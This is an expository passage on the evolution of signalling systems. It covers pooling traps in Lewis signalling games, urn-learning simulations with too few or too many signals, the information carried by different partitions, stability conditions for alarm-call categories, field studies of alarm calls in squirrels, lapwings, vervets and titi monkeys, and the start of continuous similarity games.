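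*Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of Skyrms's *Signals*, describes a population trapped in this way. State 1 comes up 90% of the time. Half the senders always use signal 1, half always use signal 2, and the receivers always do act 1, so they succeed 90% of the time. A few new senders who distinguish the states do as well as the rest. But a few new receivers who respond to the signals succeed only half the time, because most of the signals they get are uninformative. If the states were equally likely, everyone else would also succeed half the time, and the newcomers could survive.

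Huttegger studies a single large population under the replicator dynamics, in which each member sometimes sends and sometimes receives. He proves that almost every starting mix of rules leads to a signalling system when the two states are equally likely, but that a sizeable set of starting mixes leads to pooling when they are not. His simulations suggest that when one state is nearly certain, this set is almost as large as the set that leads to signalling. Argiento and colleagues report that simulated urn learners can also end up always choosing the act for the more likely state.

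In 1996 Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". These results showed otherwise, and in the later chapter he wrote, "I was wrong." However, pooling becomes more likely as its effect on success shrinks. At p = 0.9, a perfect code would raise success by only 10 percentage points.

Pooling is also easier to escape when one of the signals is unused. If every sender always uses A, and a few begin to use B only in state 2, then b₁ is zero and the ratio b₂/b₁ is infinite. Receivers who respond to B with act 2 do better immediately, however rare the signal is. Skyrms finds that pooling is unstable when all senders use the same signal, but can be stable when they use a mixture of both. A population with one shared signal is therefore well placed to adopt a second if senders first use it only in the rarer state. If the early uses of B are random errors, equally frequent in both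 states, the ratio is 1 and receivers should ignore them.

Mutation can also free a population that uses both signals. Hofbauer and Huttegger found that the outcome depends on how often receivers mutate, or experiment, compared with senders. Pooling is stable only if receivers do so less than

2(2p − 1)²/(1 − 2p + 2p²)

times as often as senders. If both experiment at the same low rate, pooling becomes stable once p rises above about 0.79. At p = 0.9, receivers would have to experiment at least 1.6 times as often as senders to escape it, and twice as often is enough for any p. The senders' experiments blur the code, while the receivers' experiments give an informative sender someone to talk to. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, later wrote that equal rates are enough to ensure signalling, but that is true only of a simplified version of the game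 with fewer rules.

Signallers also do better if players tend to meet their own kind. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 0.8, and the poolers are evenly split between the two signals. A rare signaller succeeds 80% of the time when sending to poolers but only 50% of the time when receiving from them, an average of 65%, while poolers succeed 80% of the time with each other. If a signaller meets another signaller on a fraction e of plays, where both always succeed, and a pooler on the rest, its success rate is e + 0.65(1 − e). This exceeds 0.8 when e is above about 0.43. Skyrms also places the change from pooling to signalling between 0.4 and 0.5.

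The stakes matter as much as the probabilities. If a right act in state 2 is worth m times as much as one in state 1, the required ratio falls to p/[(1 − p)m]. With p = 0.9 and m = 9, the ratio is 1, and the two states count equally. Skyrms gives the example of a predator, which may be rare but is too dangerous to ignore. An observer therefore cannot predict from frequency alone which states will get their own signals.

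### Leaving room for a new signal

An old habit can slow the adoption of a new signal even when the states are equally likely. If an urn learner has been rewarded 1,000 times for using A in state 2 and then gains one B ball, it will try B in state 2 only about once in every 1,000 plays. The proof for urn learners still guarantees eventual separation if the sender's other urn and the receiver's new urn also have the necessary balls, but separation could take a very long time.

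Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proposes a learner that avoids this problem. Its sender has an urn for each signal instead of one for each state, and the balls are marked with states. The sender goes through the signals in a fixed order, drawing one ball from each urn, and sends the first signal whose ball matches the current state. If none matches, it stays silent.

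With only one signal available, this sender gradually fills the urn with balls for state 1 and learns to send nothing in state 2. The receiver always responds to the signal with act 1. When the states are equally likely, the pair succeed half the time, as they would by pooling, but the sender has no habit in state 2 for a second signal to displace. An observer would see the signal used in only one state, so the sender would not appear to categorise.

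The difference comes from how the habits are stored. Ordinary urn learners keep a separate urn for each state. In Shearer's version, the states share each signal's urn, so each success in state 1 makes the sender less likely to use that signal in state 2. Shearer states that these learners always reach a signalling system when there are as many signals as states, however unequal the states' probabilities are. The printed proof shows this only on the assumption that every habit eventually settles at "always" or "never".

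## Simple learners with fewer signals than states

Urn learners always end up in a signalling system when there are two equally likely states and two signals, but they can't reach one when there are three states and only two signals. Barrett also simulated this kind of game, using the same urns and a fixed number of signals. In this game, each state needs its own act, all states are equally likely, and wrong acts earn nothing.

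### The ceiling on success

Suppose there are N states and M signals. In state i the sender uses signal j with probability p(i, j), and after signal j the receiver does the act for state i with probability q(j, i). The chance of success is then

success = (1/N) × the sum of p(i, j) × q(j, i) over all states and signals.

No p is greater than 1, so replacing every p with 1 cannot lower the sum. That leaves only the receiver's probabilities, which add up to 1 for each signal and so to M altogether. Therefore

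success ≤ M/N.

Players reach this ceiling with any partition of the states that uses all the signals, as long as the receiver responds to each signal only with acts that suit some state in its group. It doesn't matter how the receiver chooses among those acts. If signal A stands for states 1 and 2, a receiver who always does act 1 is right in state 1 and wrong in state 2. A receiver who tosses a coin to choose between acts 1 and 2 is right half the time in each state, which gives the same average.

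Barrett ran three such games 200 times each, for a million plays per run.

| States | Signals | Success by guessing | Ceiling | Runs that approached the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 200 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 199 |

In the one exceptional run, success approached 1/2. In all the others, the learners did about as well as players who had agreed beforehand on the best possible code.

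### Pooling with enough signals

Learners are less reliable when they have a signal for every state. Barrett ran each game 1,000 times and found that 9.6% of runs failed to approach a signalling system with three states and three signals, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight of each. A run counted as a failure if its success rate was below 0.8 after a million plays. The figure for eight states seems to use a higher cutoff, because it matches the share of runs below 0.875 in Barrett's more detailed breakdown.

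More practice hardly helps. With four states, 17 of 100 runs still failed after ten million plays, and 19 of 100 after a hundred million. But the failed runs approached a success rate of 3/4, the most that players with only three signals could achieve.

The table shows the sender's urns at the end of one failed three-state run, with the states and signals relabelled to match the earlier examples.

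| Sender's urn | A balls | B balls | C balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 186,293 | 3 | 146,829 |
| State 2 | 1 | 206,214 | 1 |
| State 3 | 2 | 126,805 | 1 |

As before, the sender's counts also determine the receiver's, so each column gives the contents of the receiver's urn for that signal. The sender uses both A and C for state 1, and the receiver responds to both with act 1. States 2 and 3 share signal B, and the receiver responds to it with act 2 about 62% of the time and act 3 about 38% of the time. The average success rate is (1 + 0.62 + 0.38)/3, or 2/3.

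To separate states 2 and 3, the players could use signal A or C for one of them. But the sender uses A or C in state 3 only about once in 42,000 tries, and the receiver would then almost certainly do act 1. The chance that the next play succeeds in state 3 with either signal is about one in 13 billion.

An observer who watched only states 2 and 3 could not tell this run from a game with two signals. In both, two states share a signal and the overall success rate is 2/3. But state 1 has two signals in the failed run instead of one. When there are as many signals as states and every signal is in use, two states can share a signal only if some other state has more than one signal.

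A different learning rule can prevent this kind of pooling. When Barrett's learners also removed a ball after each failure, though never the last of its kind, the failure rate with four states and four signals fell from 21.9% to 0.8%. With eight states, the same punishment made learning much less successful, but a milder version helped. No learning rule can raise the success rate above M/N when there are too few signals.

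Spare signals also help. Barrett ran these games 200 times each.

| States | Failures with no spare signal | With one spare | With two spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 3% | 1.5% |

Each spare signal is another chance for a state to get its own signal. But the successful codes then contain synonyms, because at least one state ends up with more than one signal.

### Which links survive

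In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved a theorem that helps explain these results. It applies to urn learners with any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. A state and a signal have a surviving link if the players keep earning rewards from that combination forever. Under the theorem, a link cannot survive if its state also has a surviving link to another signal and its signal also has a surviving link to another state.

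For example, suppose the sender uses both A and B in state 1, but only B in state 2. In state 1, A always leads to the right act, while B sometimes leads to act 2. The sender therefore earns more rewards from A and uses B less and less in state 1. As this happens, B becomes a better sign of state 2, which makes it even less useful in state 1.

The surviving links therefore form separate clusters. A cluster has either one signal and one or more states, or one state and several signals. Every cluster adds the same amount, 1/N, to the success rate. If it has one state, the receiver is always right in that state. If several states share a signal, the receiver's chances of being right in each of them add up to 1. So

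success = number of clusters / number of states.

This explains why Barrett's learners always reached the ceiling with two signals. One cluster cannot contain several states and both signals, so there must be two clusters, one for each signal, and the success rate must be 2/N. With four states and three signals, there can be two or three clusters. If there are two, one state has two signals and the other three states share the third signal, which gives a success rate of 1/2, the same as in Barrett's one exceptional run.

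Hu and colleagues also proved that every pattern allowed by the theorem has some chance of emerging, though they don't say how large. Counting the patterns is a poor guide to how often each kind emerges. With three states and three signals, two states share a signal in nine allowed patterns and only six patterns are signalling systems, yet about 90% of Barrett's runs approached a signalling system.

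The result disproves Barrett's conjecture that simulations with enough signals would never settle below a success rate of 1/2. Barrett suggested this because none of them had. With five states and five signals, the sender could use four signals for one state and the fifth for the other four states. The theorem allows this pattern, which has two clusters and a success rate of 2/5. It may be so rare that it would seldom appear in simulations.

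### Groups with nothing in common

As in the bird-language model, the states are only labels, so states that share a signal need not be alike. Suppose the four states are a little food, a lot of food, a leopard and a rainstorm, and the players have two signals. If every wrong act is equally useless, urn learners who start with one ball of each kind are just as likely to pair a little food with the leopard as with a lot of food. Four states can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so a third of the codes with two pairs put the two food states together.

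The receiver doesn't have an act for the group either. Suppose the sender always uses A in states 1 and 2. The receiver gains an act 1 ball when the state is 1 and it draws act 1, and likewise for act 2. Because the states are equally common, its successes follow the rule of the Pólya urn described earlier, so the proportions of the two acts settle at random values and neither act disappears. The 62% and 38% in the failed run are one such outcome. The receiver keeps guessing between two acts that each suit only one state. It could have a reason to treat the states alike only under a different payoff rule that made one act at least fairly good in several states.

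LaCroix's dissertation *Complex Signals* (2020) describes signallers as dividing the world into kinds while developing a code for those kinds. Urn learners do both in a single process, since the division into kinds is just the list of signals that come to dominate the sender's urns.

### The information in a partition

Although the players' success doesn't depend on which states share a signal, some partitions tell the receiver more than others. The usual measure is Shannon information. If a signal in the code comes up with probability p, the average information per signal is

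information = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all the signals in use).

The unit of information is the bit, which is what the answer to a yes-or-no question provides when both answers are equally likely. With four equally likely states and two signals, the sender has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

| Partition | Sender's rules | Best success rate | Information per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
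| 1 + 3 | 8 | 1/2 | 0.81 bits |
| All four states share one signal | 2 | 1/4 | 0 bits |

With the even split, the receiver always has two states to choose between, so it succeeds half the time. The uneven split gives the same success rate, because the receiver knows the state a quarter of the time and must choose among three states the rest of the time (¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½).

The extra information doesn't help the receiver here because it gets only one attempt. If it could try a second act after failing, it would always succeed with the even split, but only three quarters of the time with the uneven one.

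The two splits earn the same, but *Communicative Bottlenecks Lead to Maximal Information Transfer* (LaCroix, 2020) reports simulations in which learners tend to favour the partitions that carry the most information. An initial analysis of the game's stability does not predict this preference.

In the companion paper *Epistemology and the Structure of Language*, Barrett and LaCroix (2020) simulated ordinary urn learning with ten equally likely states and two signals, in 1,000 runs of a million plays each. The table compares their results with the share of the sender's rules that produce each split, excluding the two rules that use only one signal.

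| Split | Information per signal | Share of rules | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 1 bit | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| 6 + 4 | 0.97 bits | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| 7 + 3, 8 + 2 or 9 + 1 | 0.88 bits or less | 34.2% | about 18% |

The remaining 3% of runs had not reached a clear partition. Barrett and LaCroix call the even split the most common, but they count runs with six states on signal A and four on B separately from runs with four on A and six on B. Counted together, these two kinds of run outnumber those with five states on each signal. The learners mainly avoid very uneven splits, which occur about half as often as their share of the rules would suggest.

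LaCroix's partial explanation is that there are more ways to divide the states evenly. With ten states, 252 rules assign five states to each signal, while only ten assign one state to A and nine to B.

With four states, which split is most common depends on how one groups the rules. Six rules put two states on each signal, four put one state on A and three on B, and four do the reverse. If the last two groups are counted separately, as in LaCroix's method, the even split is the most common. If they are counted together, there are eight uneven rules and six even ones, so the number of rules alone would lead us to expect the less informative split more often. Barrett's 200 runs with four states and two signals cannot show which split the learners reach more often, because the success rate is 1/2 for both.

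Even with ten states, counting the rules that produce each split does not fully explain the simulation results. Barrett and LaCroix compared the simulated splits with those expected from counting, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A gap as large as the one they found would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The gap was larger with nine states and three signals, where 16% of runs gave three states to each signal, compared with about 9% of the rules that use all three signals. LaCroix leaves the rest of the explanation open.

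One possible cause is that a signal that has already earned many rewards in one state is less likely to earn a first reward in another. Suppose there are four states and two signals, and the first success comes in state 1 with signal A. The receiver's A urn now has five balls, while its B urn still has four. In state 2, the right act therefore has a 1/5 chance after A and a 1/4 chance after B, so the first reward in state 2 is slightly more likely to come from B. After five successes in state 1 with A, the chances are 1/9 and 1/4. This difference would tend to spread the states across the two signals.

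### States that are not equally common

The same effect could explain a more striking result. Barrett and LaCroix also ran the game with one state that came up half the time and nine that each came up 1/18 of the time. In the most informative partition, one signal stands for the common state and the other for all nine rare ones, so each signal is used half the time. Only two of the 1,022 sender rules that use both signals produce this partition, yet it emerged in 57% of cases. In another 28%, one rare state shared the common state's signal.

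The overall payoff doesn't favour the most informative partition here either. Players do best by getting the common state and one rare state right, for a success rate of 1/2 + 1/18, or 5/9. They can still reach this rate if the sender uses the common state's signal for several rare states, provided the sender uses the other signal for at least one. But using the common state's signal in a rare state hardly ever earns a reward, because the receiver nearly always responds with the common state's act. The other signal has a better chance of success in that state, even though any gain there reduces success in the other rare states.

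The common state tends to get its own signal because it occurs often, and the rare states end up sharing a signal, though they have nothing in common except being rare. Barrett and LaCroix conclude that a vocabulary can reflect how often things happen in the world, even if its users don't know this.

This depends on the learning rule. Barrett and LaCroix note that learners who repeat a choice after a success and change it after a failure would not even reach a stable code in these games. With too few signals, some plays always fail, so these learners never stop changing their choices.

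## Alarm calls that group predators by the escape they require

Urn learners had no reason to group one pair of states rather than another, because every wrong act was equally useless. Donaldson, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2007), in *The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world*, studied what happens when some wrong acts are worse than others, with alarm calls as their motivating example. A vervet monkey that responds to a leopard by scanning its surroundings, as it would for a snake, makes a less dangerous mistake than one that looks up and heads for cover, as it would for an eagle.

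The sender and receiver still earn the same payoff as each other, but that payoff can now take any value for each combination of state and act. One of the paper's examples has three states and four acts.

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Act 4 is never the best act when the receiver knows the state. But if the three states are equally likely and the sender has only one signal for all of them, acts 1, 2 and 3 each earn 2.67 on average, and act 4 earns 3. The receiver then does best with act 4 because it suits the whole group. The urn learners had no such act.

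### Six conditions for a stable grouping

A strategy in this model consists of a rule for sending and a rule for receiving, since each animal does both. To be evolutionarily stable, it must resist invasion by any rare alternative. The general definition allows an alternative to do equally well while it is rare, provided it does worse once its users often meet each other. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that this allowance makes no difference in games with separate roles. Suppose some mutants change only how they send, and do as well as everyone else. They still receive like everyone else, so they also do as well with each other, and selection doesn't remove them. A strategy is therefore stable only if every change to either rule lowers the payoff.

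Donaldson and colleagues prove that a strategy is evolutionarily stable if it meets the following six conditions, and only then.

1. The sender always uses the same signal in a given state.
2. The receiver always does the same act after a given signal.
3. The sender uses every signal in at least one state.
4. No two signals lead to the same act.
5. For each group of states that share a signal, a single act has the highest average payoff, and the receiver does that act.
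6. In each state, the act that follows the state's own signal earns more than the act that follows any other signal.

If condition 3 failed, the receiver could respond to the unused signal in any way without loss. If condition 4 failed, the sender could swap the two signals without loss. Condition 5 gives the receiver a reason not to change, and condition 6 does the same for the sender.

All-or-nothing payoffs with equally likely states cannot meet condition 5 when there are too few signals. Suppose there are three states, and senders use signal A in states 1 and 2 and signal B in state 3. After A, acts 1 and 2 succeed equally often, so receivers can drift until they always do act 1. Senders then fail in state 2 whichever signal they use, so they can drift to using B there, and states 2 and 3 now share a signal. If receivers drift to answering B with act 2, senders can drift to using A in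 state 3, so that states 1 and 3 share a signal instead. The success rate stays at 2/3 throughout these changes.

A small reward for a wrong act would stop this. Suppose act 1 earns 0.1 in state 2 and everything else stays the same. After A, act 1 then earns 0.55 on average and act 2 earns 0.5. In state 2, A earns 0.1 and B earns nothing. All six conditions hold, and they would still hold if the reward were 0.01. Making state 1 more common than state 2 would not be enough. Act 1 would become the single best response to A, but both signals would still earn nothing in state 2, so condition 6 would fail.

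Exact ties should be very rare in nature, because two predators are almost never equally common and equally dangerous. Without ties, the best possible grouping is always stable when there are too few signals, as long as there are enough useful acts for each signal to have its own. The sender and receiver get the same payoff, so any change that helped one would help both, and no change can improve on the best grouping. Earlier models had implied that alarm systems with only a few calls could not last.

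An observer can also see a category that lasts while the response to it changes. In another of the paper's examples, act 1 earns 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, act 2 earns 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and act 3 earns 2 in state 3 and nothing in the other states. If states 1 and 2 share a signal, receivers can drift between acts 1 and 2. But both acts earn more than act 3 in those states, so the sender has no reason to use the other signal, which leads to act 3, for either of them.

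### Trapped in the second-best grouping

The best grouping may not be the only stable one. Donaldson and colleagues give an example with three equally likely states and two signals.

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

There are three ways to divide the states into two groups. The next table shows the best that receivers can do with each.

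| Groups | Best acts | Payoffs in states 1, 2 and 3 | Average | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | Act 1, act 3 | 7, 4, 10 | 7 | Yes |
| 1 alone, 2 and 3 together | Act 1, act 2 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 together, 2 alone | Act 3, act 2 | 0, 6, 10 | 5.33 | No |

The last grouping fails condition 6 because, in state 1, the sender's usual signal leads to act 3, which has a payoff of 0, while the other signal leads to act 2, which has a payoff of 2.

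At least one electronic copy of the paper gives the first row of payoffs as 7, 0, 2 instead of 7, 2, 0. With the row 7, 0, 2, the last grouping would earn 6 and meet all six conditions, but the paper says it is unstable, so the 0 and the 2 were probably swapped. The other two groupings are stable and earn the same in either version.

Suppose a population has settled on the grouping that has an average payoff of 6, with signal A for state 1 and signal B for states 2 and 3. To reach the better grouping, senders must start using A in state 2, and receivers must start responding to B with act 3. If only the senders change, the payoff in state 2 falls from 6 to 4 and the average falls to 5.33. If only the receivers change, the payoff rises by 5 in state 3 but falls by 6 in state 2, and the average falls to 5.67. Natural selection therefore selects against either change alone, although both together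 would raise the average to 7.

Two populations with the same predators and the same escapes could therefore end up with different categories. Payoffs limit which groupings can last, but which of these a population uses can depend on its history.

### A way out through an unused signal

Adding a third signal, C, to this example gives the players a way out of the trap. With a signal for each state, they could earn (7 + 6 + 10)/3, or about 7.67. At first nobody uses C, so condition 3 fails and the old strategy is no longer stable. Receivers may still have some tendency to respond to C, and that tendency can drift because it doesn't affect their payoffs.

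States 1 and 2 already get their best acts, so only state 3 could gain from a change. It currently earns 5. If receivers would answer C with acts 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃, using C in state 3 earns

5y₂ + 10y₃.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this is more than 5 whenever y₃ is greater than y₁. So once receivers have drifted until they would answer C with act 3 more often than with act 1, selection favours senders who use C in state 3. It then favours receivers who always answer C with act 3. The population reaches full separation without passing through a lower payoff.

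A similar route starts from the grouping that earns 7, where state 2 gains from switching to C once y₂ is more than twice y₃. Both routes depend on drift, and the model gives no estimate of how long that would take.

Once each of the three states has its own signal, no signal is left over and the code is stable. With more signals than states, the code can keep drifting forever. Donaldson and colleagues describe a game with two states, two acts and three signals in which the code can reverse.

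| What receivers drift to doing | Signal for state 1 afterwards | Signal for state 2 afterwards | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | A | B | C |
| Answering C with act 2 | A | C | B |
| Answering B with act 1 | B | C | A |
| Answering A with act 2 | B | A | C |

Every play succeeds along the way, even though A and B end up with swapped meanings. Transmission errors can prevent this swap. If receivers sometimes mistake one signal for another, their responses to all three signals have consequences, and the sender has a reason to prefer signals that are harder to confuse.

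### Separating looks from escape

The model predicts that predators requiring a similar escape will share an alarm call, whether or not they look alike. The best tests are cases in which grouping predators by appearance would give different categories from grouping them by escape.

Mateo, drawing on earlier field studies, describes two alarm calls in Belding's ground squirrels. The squirrels trill at slow-moving predators, mainly coyotes and badgers, and at others that pose no immediate threat, such as a perched bird of prey. They whistle at fast-moving predators, which usually come from the air, and at ground predators that are already very close. Squirrels that hear a trill typically stand on their hind legs and look around. Those that hear a whistle usually crouch or run to a burrow, and scan the area only once they are safe.

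The squirrels therefore give the same call for a perched hawk as for a coyote, and a different call for a hawk in flight, even though the two hawks look much more alike. The calls group predators by how quickly the squirrels must act. Recorded alarm calls have similar effects on a related species. *Responses to Alarm Calls by California Ground Squirrels* reports that females who heard "chatter" calls ran and then quickly stood upright, which was distinctly different from how they reacted to a whistle.

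For birds, Donaldson and colleagues cite the southern lapwing, a ground-nesting bird of open country. In *Anti-predatory behavior of lapwings*, Walters (1990) recorded more than 700 encounters with possible predators while watching southern lapwings in Venezuela and two related species in Kenya. Southern lapwings ignored a hawk that specialises in fish but responded strongly to other large hawks. The Kenyan species usually ignored vultures, but often called when a tawny eagle, which looks and flies much like a vulture, was circling among them.

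The contrast was even clearer with larger animals. Incubating lapwings spread their wings in a display when cows or Walters's vehicle came close to the nest, but they treated pigs as predators, with alarm calls and other defences. Cows and vehicles can crush eggs, while pigs might eat them. Birds that grouped intruders by looks would be unlikely to put a cow with a vehicle and a pig with a hawk. However, the display towards cows is directed at the intruder, not at other lapwings, so it is better evidence of how the birds classify dangers than of how they share signals.

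The calls fit grouping by escape less well. Donaldson and colleagues describe the lapwings' call to hawks as an aerial alarm call, but Walters writes that lapwings have no distinct calls for aerial and terrestrial predators. Most of their alarm calls shade into one another. The exception is a separate call for reptiles, which only southern lapwings give. Chicks that hear it move away and stay alert, whereas the usual alarm call makes them crouch. Walters thinks moving is safer because a reptile could catch a motionless chick more easily. The reptile call supports grouping by escape, but reptiles also look alike, so grouping by appearance would predict the same call.

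The ordinary alarm call may contain finer distinctions. Chicks that could not see the predator ran to cover before crouching if the adults were calling at a mammal, but crouched at once if they were calling at a bird. Walters did not have enough recordings to find out what the chicks were responding to. Walters's assessment of the dangers is also partly guesswork. Walters saw baboons take lapwing eggs but never saw any predator take a chick or an adult, and judged the danger from most species by what was known of their diets.

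*The Evolution of Urgency‐Based and Functionally Referential Alarm Calls in Ground‐Dwelling Species* (Furrer and Manser, 2009) argues that complex habitats favour calls for particular predators because each predator requires a different escape, while one escape seems to be enough in open country. However, the review *Mongoose alarm calls* points out that Cape ground squirrels live alongside meerkats and still have calls based on urgency. Donaldson's model can accommodate this if the two species escape in different ways. But to test the model, researchers have to establish independently of the calls which escapes work, because otherwise any set of calls could be made to fit.

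### The vervet calls and their reanalysis

The best-known alarm calls are those of vervet monkeys. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) played recordings of these calls to wild vervets when no predator was present. Leopard alarms made the monkeys run into trees, eagle alarms made them look up, and snake alarms made them look down.

Researchers came to describe such calls as functionally referential. Scarantino and Clay (2014) explain in *Contextually variable signals can be functionally referential* that the usual definition has two parts. Callers must give the call reliably in response to one kind of thing and seldom to anything else, and listeners must respond suitably to the call alone, without seeing its cause or having other clues.

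According to Donaldson, alarm calls seem to name predators when each type of predator requires its own escape. When the right response depends on urgency, the calls need only indicate urgency. Vervet calls fit this account, but they can't show that escape matters more than appearance, because leopards, eagles and snakes differ in both. The same fit and limitation apply to the calls of wild Sichuan snub-nosed monkeys, which have one call for birds of prey and another for ground predators. In the playback experiment *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* (2025), 30 males heard both calls from unfamiliar callers and responded appropriately to each.

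Young vervets seem to rely on appearance when they give alarms. Seyfarth and colleagues found that infants gave leopard alarms to various mammals, eagle alarms to many birds and snake alarms to snakelike objects. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, adds that infants give eagle alarms to falling leaves, while adults give them almost exclusively to the martial eagle, the most dangerous bird of prey. Infants can't be copying adults when they call at leaves or doves, because adults don't call at these. They seem to start with broad groups and learn which members are harmless.

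Green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, offer further evidence that the starting groups are inherited. When Fischer and colleagues flew a drone over a population in West Africa, the monkeys gave alarm calls and some ran for cover. The calls were very similar to those vervets give for eagles, although the two species' last common ancestor lived about two million years ago. When the researchers later played only the drone's sound, the monkeys scanned the sky. They had quickly learned what the new sound meant, but they appear to have already had the call they gave for the drone.

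Adult vervet calls proved less specific than the early work suggested. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) measured the acoustic features of the original recordings and used a statistical procedure to predict what had prompted each call. The procedure was right for 98.7% of females' alarm calls, but its accuracy fell to 71.4% when they added similar-sounding calls from fights.

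| Context of the female's call | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Ground predators, mostly leopards | 94.5% |
| Snakes | 90.9% |
| Eagles | 81.6% |
| Fights between groups | 55.1% |
| Fights within the group | 47.2% |

Only the females' call for ground predators clearly met the production half of the definition. Some calls given during fights between groups closely resembled the snake alarm. A python and a rival group have little in common, but the original vervet researchers suggested that both calls alert the group and summon help. If so, the two situations require a similar response, and the resemblance is consistent with the model. Price and colleagues also consider whether the calls are alike because both situations put the caller in a similar emotional state.

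Male and female vervets also give different alarm calls to the same ground predators. Dubreuil, Notman and colleagues (2024) compared these calls in *Sex differences in the acoustic structure of terrestrial alarm calls*. If both calls produce the same escape, they violate condition 4 of the model, in which such synonyms are unstable. In the model, however, only the act affects the payoff. Price and colleagues suggest that the male's bark may also advertise his fitness, which would give males a reason to keep it.

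Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, tested how listeners respond to a call used in two situations. Male vervets in South Africa bark both at ground predators and during fights between groups. The researchers played a male's bark to eight females, once during a fight between groups and once in calm conditions. During the fight, the females looked towards the loudspeaker for less time and were less vigilant. None of them startled, whereas half did in calm conditions. Their responses did not detectably depend on whether the male had originally barked at a predator or a rival group, though the experiment used only one recording of each kind, both from the same male.

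In the signalling game the receiver sees only the signal, but these females could also tell that a fight was going on. If listeners can usually distinguish two states from context, a separate call for each adds little. The occasional mistake can still be serious. Deshpande once saw a jackal stalk a vervet during a fight between groups. Monkeys near the fighting gave alarm calls, but those further away hardly reacted, and the stalked vervet escaped up a tree only at the last moment.

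### What a playback can reveal about the caller

A playback experiment plays calls through a loudspeaker with no predator present, so if listeners respond differently to two calls, the difference must come from the calls. This is good evidence about what listeners can do with a call, but it cannot show whether the original caller was thinking of an eagle, was frightened, or had simply inherited a link between a shape in the sky and a particular sound. Palazzolo (2024), in *A case for animal reference*, notes that the researchers who introduced functional reference meant it to be neutral about such mental processes.

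Even the content of the call is hard to determine. Price and colleagues note that an eagle alarm might refer to a kind of bird, an escape strategy or both. Donaldson's conditions help to explain the difficulty. In a stable code, each signal has one group of states and one act, and no two signals share an act. The readings "eagle" and "take cover" therefore fit the record of plays equally well.

Real listeners provide a little more evidence, because they don't always respond to the same call in the same way. Fischer notes that vervets consider their own position when deciding whether to run out of a tree or further up it. This counts against the call being a single fixed instruction such as "climb". But a listener could behave this way without any idea of the predator if it had one habit for when it is in a tree and another for when it is on the ground.

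Titi monkeys, small South American primates, show how much a caller's categories may differ from what listeners learn. *The As and Bs of titi monkey linguistics* (Berthet, Mesbahi and Leroux, 2026) reviews experiments in which six wild groups saw stuffed predators and heard recordings of live ones. A stuffed bird of prey drew mostly A-calls, and a stuffed cat or tayra, a large relative of the weasel, drew mostly B-calls. Earlier researchers took A-calls to mean a predator in the air and B-calls to mean one on the ground, but recorded calls of an ocelot, a ground predator, often drew A-calls, and the monkeys also gave B-calls when they met a deer or climbed down to feed.

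Berthet and colleagues conclude that A-calls reflect high arousal in the caller and B-calls lower arousal. In 12 of the 18 sequences that contained both, the A-calls tended to come first, as expected if the caller was startled and then calmed down. Yet listeners learned something about the predator. The more pairs of B-calls a sequence contained, the less they looked up and the more they looked towards the loudspeaker. They may have inferred that a very alarmed companion had probably seen a bird of prey. An observer who saw only the listeners would reasonably conclude that the calls stood for types of predator, even if the caller was expressing only its own alarm.

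These findings have divided researchers over whether functional reference is still a useful idea. Fischer argues that it no longer is, because few calls meet the definition and even those that do are produced very differently from words. Snowdon, reviewing the work that followed the vervet study, likewise finds clear evidence of predator-specific alarms in only a few other species. Scarantino and Clay would instead relax the definition, so that a call can refer to different things in different contexts. Palazzolo objects that almost any animal signal would then qualify.

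Learning more about callers requires measuring them, and Berthet and colleagues propose recording their heart rate or skin temperature as they call. If their account is right, a titi monkey's arousal should predict its call better than the type of predator does. Even a clear result would not show whether the monkey also recognises the predator. Price and colleagues point out that vervets can tell apart far more things than they have calls for.

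## States on a continuous scale

The predators in the alarm-call models come in a few distinct kinds, but many things worth signalling about vary by degree. An eagle can be at any distance, and a mango at any stage of ripeness. A continuous scale has infinitely many states, so no finite vocabulary can have a separate signal for each, but neighbouring states call for similar acts. Someone who wants a ripe mango will be nearly as pleased with one a day short of its best.

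Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, built this into a signalling game. In a similarity game, or sim-max game, each state is a point in a space, and each act is a point placed at the state it suits best. The closer the act is to the state, the more both players earn. Suppose ripeness runs from 0 to 1 and the loss is the squared distance between state and act. If the true ripeness is 0.6, a receiver who prepares for 0.5 loses 0.01, and one who prepares for 0.1 loses 0.25.

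### Why the groups have no gaps

Suppose the receiver answers signal A with act 0.2 and signal B with act 0.6. The sender does best to send the signal whose act is closer to the state, so it sends A for states below 0.4 and B for states above 0.4. The result is a Voronoi partition, which assigns every point in a space to the nearest of a few chosen points, as a map might assign each house to its nearest school.

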